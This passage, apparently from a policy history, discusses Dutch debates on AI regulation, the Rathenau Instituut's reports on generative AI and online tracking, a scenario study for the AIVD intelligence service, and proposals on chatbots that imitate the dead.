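Members of the centre-right VVD raised the opposite concern in the House. They feared that documentation and assessments would burden small companies and harm the country's competitive position. The Commission had estimated that compliance would cost the developer of a high-risk system about €10,000. That is 5 per cent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of €200,000, and 0.05 per cent for one with €20 million.

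Blok and colleagues replied that people must be able to trust AI before innovation and growth can follow. They promised to study the effects on small businesses and to keep the burden as low as possible without reducing protection. Small companies would also get priority in "regulatory sandboxes", where they can develop and test a system under a regulator's guidance. The ministers noted that more than three quarters of the companies in a Commission consultation had not mentioned compliance costs as a potential problem. At least 14 per cent of small and medium-sized companies had mentioned them, as had 13 per cent of large ones.

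These figures are weak evidence because companies answered before they knew the final rules, and similar levels of concern do not mean a similar burden. The argument about trust is plausible, but it concerns the market as a whole and does not help a small developer who cannot afford the assessment.

Johan Wolswinkel, a professor of administrative law in Tilburg, gave a better reply at a Senate meeting on 12 October 2021, recorded in the Eerste Kamer's *Verslag van een deskundigenbijeenkomst* (2021). He argued that developers have no reason to make AI explainable if lawmakers accept that it is a black box, whereas a legal requirement gives them one. The week before, Jonker had told senators that building a second, readable model to explain the first would roughly double the development time or require more powerful computers. Rules can therefore direct innovation towards systems that people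 can check, but these systems are more expensive to develop.

The objection persisted. The Act's rules on most listed high-risk uses were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, as part of a package to reduce the burden on companies.

### The Senate's expert meetings

The Senate's justice committee had set up a working group on AI in autumn 2020. The group was mainly concerned with algorithmic decision-making by the government, after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. The Rathenau Instituut wrote a preparatory paper, proposed experts and commented on their papers and slides. This gave it considerable influence over what senators heard, though the experts did not have to accept its comments. Jonker told the senators that the institute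 had questioned one of the slides, which stayed in.

Kool attended the working group's closed meeting on 18 May 2021 with Jurriën Hamer and Roos de Jong. The chair, Jeroen Recourt, welcomed them as colleagues for the duration of the project. The Eerste Kamer's *Verslag van de besloten bijeenkomst van de werkgroep AI* (2021) ends just before their planned discussion with the senators about the next steps, so it does not record what Kool said there.

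At that meeting, Albert Meijer, a professor of public management in Utrecht, advised the senators to regulate how organisations use an algorithm and to worry less about the algorithm itself. His group had compared the Dutch police's crime prediction system with a similar one in Berlin. Officers in Amsterdam had more freedom to depart from the software's advice than those in Berlin, so similar software can have quite different results for citizens.

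Marlies van Eck, a legal scholar who had worked at the tax authority, said that many officials could not depart from the software even if they wanted to. She proposed a "Kafka button" for exceptional cases. She also supported broad impact assessments, in which an agency examines the effects on people's rights beforehand. But municipalities had told her that these could become box-ticking exercises and prevent the discussion they were meant to start.

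The institute's preparatory paper had suggested that IT staff alone now translate laws into software. At the October meeting, Mariette Lokin, a legal adviser at the tax authority, said this was only partly true, because lawyers and programmers do work together. They had lacked a structured method for doing so, which Lokin's group had tried to develop.

The Rathenau Instituut's *Algoritmische overheidsbesluitvorming* ("Algorithmic government decision-making"), the closing paper of September 2022, turned the experts' advice into ten options for the Senate. It identified a gap in parliamentary control. The Senate had never voted on the police's crime prediction system, because the system fell under an existing law on police data. One option was to make impact assessments compulsory and report them to parliament, which would help close this gap. Other options were a yearly "data budget" listing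 the government's data flows, a ban on certain AI decisions without human involvement, and temporary laws that lapse unless an evaluation is favourable.

The paper also warned that simple systems can do serious harm. The benefits scandal had shown this for software that follows fixed rules and doesn't learn from data. The Commission's original definition of AI covered much ordinary automation, and the Dutch government had criticised it as too broad. The warning became more important when the adopted Act excluded systems that only carry out rules written by people, which left Dutch law to deal with much of the software that decides on fines and benefits.

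### Can the law keep up?

In the closing paper, the institute rejected the idea that technology develops too fast for lawmakers. It argued that developers have to take existing law into account from the start, and that some problems, such as the power of large platforms and the difficulty of explaining AI decisions, last for many years. European privacy law had shown that technology can also follow legislation.

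This is convincing for lasting problems, but less so for new products. ChatGPT appeared two months after the paper, and the Commission's proposal had no separate rules for the kind of model behind it. Lawmakers added such rules before the Act was adopted, but the rules took effect almost three years after ChatGPT's release. The institute returned to these models in its 2023 Scan on generative AI.

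The WRR took a longer view in its 2021 report *Opgave AI*. It called AI a "system technology", comparable to electricity or the combustion engine, which changes the whole of society over decades and in ways that nobody can fully predict. It gave the government five tasks:

- demystification, or correcting false hopes and fears about AI;
- contextualisation, or creating the conditions in which AI works in practice;
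- engagement, or involving citizens and civil society;
- regulation;
- positioning, or securing the country's competitiveness and safety internationally.

The institute had long worked on engagement under the name of technological citizenship, and its proposals to the Senate mostly concern regulation. They pay little attention to international competition, which the WRR treats as a separate task. The two bodies also differ in how much they expect from a law. If AI resembles electricity, the government will have to keep revising its rules for decades. That would support the institute's proposal for regular evaluations, but make it less likely that a clear legal framework can settle the main questions early.

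Both approaches need members of parliament who have time for the subject. Five of the 75 senators attended the expert meeting of 12 October 2021. According to the Tweede Kamer, four members were present when its committee for digital affairs later debated AI and the cabinet's response to the WRR.

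## Generative AI, online tracking and intelligence services, 2023–2026

### Generative AI and the advice to hold back

After ChatGPT had reached millions of users, the interior ministry asked the Rathenau Instituut for a short study of generative AI. Jurriën Hamer, Kool, Bo Hijstek, Quirine van Eeden and Djurre Das wrote it, using literature, interviews and a workshop with officials. The institute published it in December 2023 as *Generatieve AI*. The English edition, *Generative AI*, includes additions up to March 2024.

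Most of the risks were already familiar, but generative AI makes them worse. The collections of text used to train chatbots are too large to check for bias as thoroughly as a small dataset, so nobody could guarantee that such a model would not discriminate. The technology also makes disinformation cheaper to produce and AI decisions harder to explain. It uses a lot of energy and gives more power to a few technology companies. The evidence for these claims is uneven. In August 2023, the American watchdog NewsGuard found 37 websites that used chatbots to rewrite other outlets' articles. In March 2024, it found 739 AI-generated news sites with little human oversight. The two counts seem to cover different kinds of site, so they don't show a twentyfold increase.

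The institute called other risks new, including the use of artists' work as training data, the loss of human skills and the influence of technology companies on science. They were new mainly to policy, since Dutch governments had paid them little attention in the previous four years, but the institute had published on technology and work in 2015. The worry about skills is that people sometimes have to do simple work before they can do difficult work. A student who has never written an essay may not be able to judge one written by a chatbot, whereas an experienced writer loses less by using the same tool.

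In the Rathenau Instituut's press release, *Risks of generative AI necessitate restraint in use*, Kool said that politicians had to act immediately, but that their policies would take time to work. Until then, all citizens and organisations had to ask themselves whether they could use the technology responsibly. The headline is stronger than Kool's statement, which doesn't tell anyone to stop using generative AI. Neither Kool nor the scan gives a clear test for responsible use, so a hospital and a student could both easily decide that their own use is fine.

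The scan's comparison with mobile phones is a better argument for restraint early on, while it is still possible to change course. People adopted phones because they were convenient, and by the time many worried about the effects on health, phones had become almost impossible to avoid.

### How the scan has aged

The institute's doubts about what the technology could do are now the most outdated part of its analysis. In 2023 it questioned how far a statistical system could represent concepts and causes, and considered generative AI too unreliable for important processes such as medical diagnosis, though it expected the systems to improve and to work with other software. AI systems have since proved famous mathematical conjectures, and they often complete programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

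The scan's water-use estimate is probably much too high for current chatbots. It cites a study that put the cooling water for a conversation of 20 to 50 replies at about half a litre. In August 2025 Google reported that a median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.26 millilitres, which comes to between 5 and 13 millilitres for the same conversation. Google's figure leaves out the water used to generate electricity, so the two are not fully comparable. Total water use can still grow as more people use chatbots.

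Later evidence gives more support to the concern about creative work. The Boekmanstichting (2025), a Dutch research institute for arts and culture, reports that some photographers have stopped working because of competition from generative AI. Hundreds of writers and translators have complained that companies trained AI on their work without permission. The institute adds that there is little current research on the effects, so these cases show that the harm is real but not how common it is.

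The advice to hold back had little visible effect. In April 2025 the government replaced its December 2023 provisional position on generative AI. Five weeks later, the directors of the government's research institutes (Rijkskennisinstituten) adopted a framework for using generative AI in research, the *Kader voor waardevolle, verantwoorde en ethische inzet van generatieve AI* (2025). *'We need guidelines'*, published by Utrecht University's news site DUB, cites a survey by the publisher Elsevier in which 58 per cent of scientists in the Netherlands used some form of AI.

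The institute's later work on science reflects this change. The Rathenau Instituut (2026) acknowledges that generative AI can speed up and enrich research, but sets these benefits against its energy use, the dependence on technology companies and the exploitation of workers. It criticises the lack of long-term thinking about these choices in the Netherlands.

### From a page view to an advertisement

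Online tracking means collecting and analysing data on what people do on websites and in apps, often to choose which advertisements they see. After a petition to ban tracking, the House's committee for digital affairs asked the institute how it works and how it affects public values. Das, Wals and colleagues (2025) answered that June in *De prijs van gratis internet*. They describe six steps in the process, though not every advertisement involves all of them.

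When someone opens a newspaper article online, the browser also loads small pieces of code that the newspaper has allowed other companies to place on the page. This code reads a cookie, a text file that distinguishes the reader's browser from others. Even without cookies, trackers can often recognise a computer by its "fingerprint", the combination of its screen size, fonts, time zone and other settings. Unusual privacy software may make a computer easier to recognise, because fewer computers have the same settings.

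Companies then combine the visit with other data. An email address can connect the reader's laptop to their phone, and data brokers, which buy and sell personal information, add public records and past purchases. Large brokers claim to have 11,000 to 30,000 pieces of data on each internet user. Software uses these data to build a profile of the reader's likely interests, health or income, and to calculate how likely they are to respond to a particular advertisement.

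While the page loads, an automated auction offers the advertising space to companies. A shoe company might expect one click per 1,000 views from readers with this profile, but one per 5,000 from readers it knows nothing about. If a click is worth €1, the company can bid up to €1 per 1,000 views for the first group and 20 cents for the second. This difference gives the newspaper a reason to allow tracking.

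The winning company shows its advertisement and then tracks what the reader does next, but this tracking is less reliable than it seems. If 20 of 1,000 people who see the advertisement buy the shoes, but 18 would have bought them anyway, the advertisement has produced only two sales. Das and colleagues point out that researchers find it hard to tell which buyers the advertisement persuaded. Advertisers may therefore be paying for tracking that mostly finds people who were already going to buy.

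The data can also harm people in ways unrelated to shopping. A conservative group bought data from the dating app Grindr to find out which priests might be gay. Das and colleagues found that many companies break the European laws meant to protect people. Some apps and websites start tracking before users consent, or continue after they refuse.

### Could the internet do without tracking?

Das and colleagues set out three directions for policy. The first is for the government to improve the present system through better information, clearer rules and stricter enforcement. They doubt this would be enough, and ask politicians to consider two bigger changes.

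Contextual advertising matches advertisements to the subject of the page. Every reader of the running article would see the same shoes, and advertisers would not need profiles of them. The evidence on revenue is mixed. When Ster, which sells advertising for the Dutch public broadcaster, introduced a clear cookie banner in 2018, only 10 per cent of visitors agreed to advertising cookies. It switched to contextual advertising, and people clicked on the advertisements about as often as before. The technology site Tweakers made the same switch in May 2022 but returned to tracking in February 2024 because its advertising income had fallen sharply. Advertisers had found the results harder to measure and disliked having to make separate banner advertisements for one site.

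*The New York Times* is a weaker example. The share of readers who clicked rose by 40 per cent after the newspaper stopped using outside companies' data, but it still uses data on what readers do on its own site and apps, so its success is weak evidence about advertising without any tracking.

A publisher might lose revenue by switching from tracked to contextual advertisements. According to one estimate in the report, a tracked advertisement yields between 50 cents and $3, and a contextual one between 10 and 30 cents, presumably per 1,000 views. However, a British study found that intermediaries can take about 49 per cent of what advertisers spend. At that rate, a publisher would receive 51 cents from a $1 tracked advertisement, which is still 21 cents more than if it sold a contextual one directly and kept the full 30 cents.

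This calculation assumes that tracking continues elsewhere. Tweakers lost advertisers who could move their budgets to sites that still tracked users, which they couldn't do under a European ban. Prices for contextual ads would probably rise, though nobody knows by how much. One site's failure is therefore poor evidence against a ban, but Ster's success with a large public broadcaster's audience doesn't prove that small websites would survive a ban.

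The other alternative is paid access without tracking. Das and colleagues distinguish it from "pay or okay", in which users either pay or accept tracking. Critics say this turns privacy into something people have to buy. IAB Europe, the advertising industry's association, replies that nobody has a right to free services offline either. This is a fair point about a newspaper, but less so about a social network that all of a person's friends use, since the person cannot easily go elsewhere. Requiring every user to pay would also exclude people who cannot afford it, so the report suggests exploring financial support for them.

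### The government's reply

In September, the Rathenau Instituut's *Reactie op de NDS* (2025), a message to parliament on the national digital strategy, asked politicians to prioritise a debate on online business models. State secretary Van Marum responded to the tracking report on 19 December 2025, in the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). He agreed that tracking carries risks for individuals and society but did not choose either of the larger changes.

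His best point was that the two alternatives overlap, because both require a ban or limit on personalised advertising. Each website would then decide whether to use contextual advertising, charge its visitors or do both. The report's list of options supports him, since both directions begin with the same call for European restrictions. The political decision is therefore whether to restrict personalised advertising, and companies can be left to choose their business model.

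Van Marum worried that a ban would make it harder for small businesses to find customers and that more websites would charge for access. He wanted further research and European cooperation before deciding. In the meantime, he promised simpler cookie rules and public dialogues about the risks. The ministry had set aside €500,000 for extra supervision of cookies and tracking from 2024 to 2026, and €350,000 a year from 2027.

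His caution about a national ban is reasonable, since the Netherlands can't change the European advertising market alone. But nearly all his concrete measures belong to the first direction, which Das and colleagues doubted would be enough, and he set no deadline for deciding on the other directions. He also sent the reply to the Senate to fulfil a promise, made in March 2023, to investigate the sharing of personal data online (Van Marum (2025), in *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*), though the reply called for more investigation.

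### A study for the intelligence service

The tracking report largely leaves out intelligence services, which also collect data online. Wals, Karstens, Hijstek and Kool covered these services in *Signals for the Future* (*Signalen voor de toekomst*, December 2025), written for the General Intelligence and Security Service (AIVD). They used scenarios to explore how people might communicate in ten years' time.

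Researchers usually build scenarios, or possible futures, by combining several uncertain developments in different ways, then ask what each combination would mean for a decision made today. In one future, for example, people might talk mostly through glasses and earbuds with built-in AI. In another, they might distrust such devices and meet in person. A law written for telephones and email could leave the first group unprotected, while an intelligence service that relied on intercepting messages would learn little about the second. Researchers can use scenarios to find such weaknesses, but not to determine which future is more likely.

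Wals and her co-authors called for legal limits on the use of new data sources and for clearer oversight. The tracking report helps explain why these sources matter. Wearable devices can record heart rate, pupil reflexes and brain activity, and software may infer feelings or illness from these data. Chatbots collect data on the people who talk to them. An intelligence service with access to such data could learn things that a telephone tap would not reveal, including about people it does not suspect of anything.

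The AIVD was both the client and the organisation whose powers were at stake. It has an interest in knowing where people will leave traces, which a study of future communication can help it find out. Asking how contact between people will change also makes it easy to discuss how the service should adapt, but harder to ask whether it needs its present powers.

The recommendations would restrict what the AIVD may do, which is some evidence that the client did not control the outcome. This evidence is not conclusive, because clear legal limits can also benefit a service by protecting its staff and making its work easier to defend in public. The institute's August 2026 message to parliament is better evidence, because in it the institute repeated the call for limits to the politicians who would decide on the law.

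### Chatbots that imitate the dead

In *Trouw*, Kool and Hijstek proposed a "data codicil", modelled on the donor codicil, that would let people decide in advance about chatbots that imitate them after their death. The scan had already described such chatbots and raised the question of whether they help people grieve. It also noted that software could now copy a voice from a few seconds of sound, so a single voicemail might be enough.

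The argument for a codicil is that the dead cannot object, and recording a wish takes little effort. Without a recorded wish, relatives or a company have to guess what the person would have wanted. European data protection law covers only living people and leaves rules for the dead to each country.

The hardest problem is what to do about people who record no preference, who would probably be the majority. The Dutch organ donation law registers adults who don't respond as having no objection. The same default would allow companies to imitate most of the dead, while the opposite default would stop a widow from making a chatbot that her husband would have liked. Refusal seems the safer default, because the benefits of these chatbots are uncertain, whereas organ donation can save a life.

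A codicil would also be difficult to enforce. A son could upload his mother's messages to a foreign service at home, and nobody would know. The rule would work better against companies that sell such chatbots, which could be required to check a register first. Even then, the dead person's permission doesn't protect the living. The messages used to train the chatbot contain other people's words too, and one child may find comfort in it while another finds it unbearable. The family would still need a way to resolve that disagreement, even if a codicil settled what the dead person wanted.

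### The argument for using AI more

Some politicians think the Netherlands should worry more about missing out on AI's benefits. In *AI-kansen optimaal benutten* ("Making the best use of AI's opportunities"), VVD member Claire Martens-America proposed a House round table on how the country could benefit most from AI. Experts from the public sector and companies would explain which policies encourage AI use and which slow it down. A third group would discuss setting up a Dutch AI hub.

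This side has a good argument that restraint has drawbacks too, and the scan hardly addresses it. The scan itself cites a study in which AI suggestions helped customer service staff, especially the less experienced, and describes how the technology could reduce paperwork in hospitals. If a hospital waits two years for better rules, its doctors lose the time they could have saved. A fair judgement has to count this loss along with the harm from errors. But the round table's questions are also one-sided, since none is about who might be harmed.

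The government had been trying to do both. In June 2024, according to the Tweede Kamer, members of the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA wanted strict regulation first, and the government repeated its argument to them that rules build trust in AI. It also listed its investments, including €80 million for a national laboratory for AI in education and €13.5 million for GPT-NL, a Dutch language model for public purposes. The institute had supported GPT-NL as an alternative to the large technology companies. But by the scan's estimate, training a model with computing power similar to theirs would cost about $100 million, so GPT-NL could hardly compete with them directly.

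Laurens Dassen, a member for the pro-European party Volt, argues in his 2026 policy note *Initiatiefnota van het lid Dassen over kunstmatige intelligentie* that the House already leans towards AI's opportunities. He counted 40 motions mainly about AI's benefits and 29 that expressed concern. Among the motions that asked for a change in the rules, seven called for deregulation and eight for regulation. Dassen's stronger finding is that AI received little attention overall, at around 25 motions a year. He wants a tax on companies that replace workers with AI and a council of AI experts. The government had been working on such a council in 2024, ten years after senators first asked whether a committee should advise on the ethics of digitisation.

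Kool's work in 2026 covers both sides of this debate. *Naar een beter digitaal Nederland*, which updates the Rathenau Instituut's 2021 overview, has chapters on reducing digital dependence and making the online environment safe, but also one on innovation for social goals. The institute has not always favoured the strictest rule. The coalition agreement of January 2026 included a ban on certain recommendation algorithms. In a June position paper, the Rathenau Instituut (2026) advised the House that these algorithms should be changed rather than banned, because a ban could conflict with freedom of expression.

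The public seems closer to the institute's caution than to the enthusiasm for opportunities. *Burgerdialogen tonen ongemak over digitale toekomst* (Van Trigt, 2026) reports that Willemine Willems, who leads the institute's citizen dialogues, has found much unease and resistance. Unease doesn't show that a technology is harmful, and people who attend a dialogue may not be typical. But people may refuse to use systems they don't trust, which gives politicians who want faster adoption a practical reason to deal with the risks.
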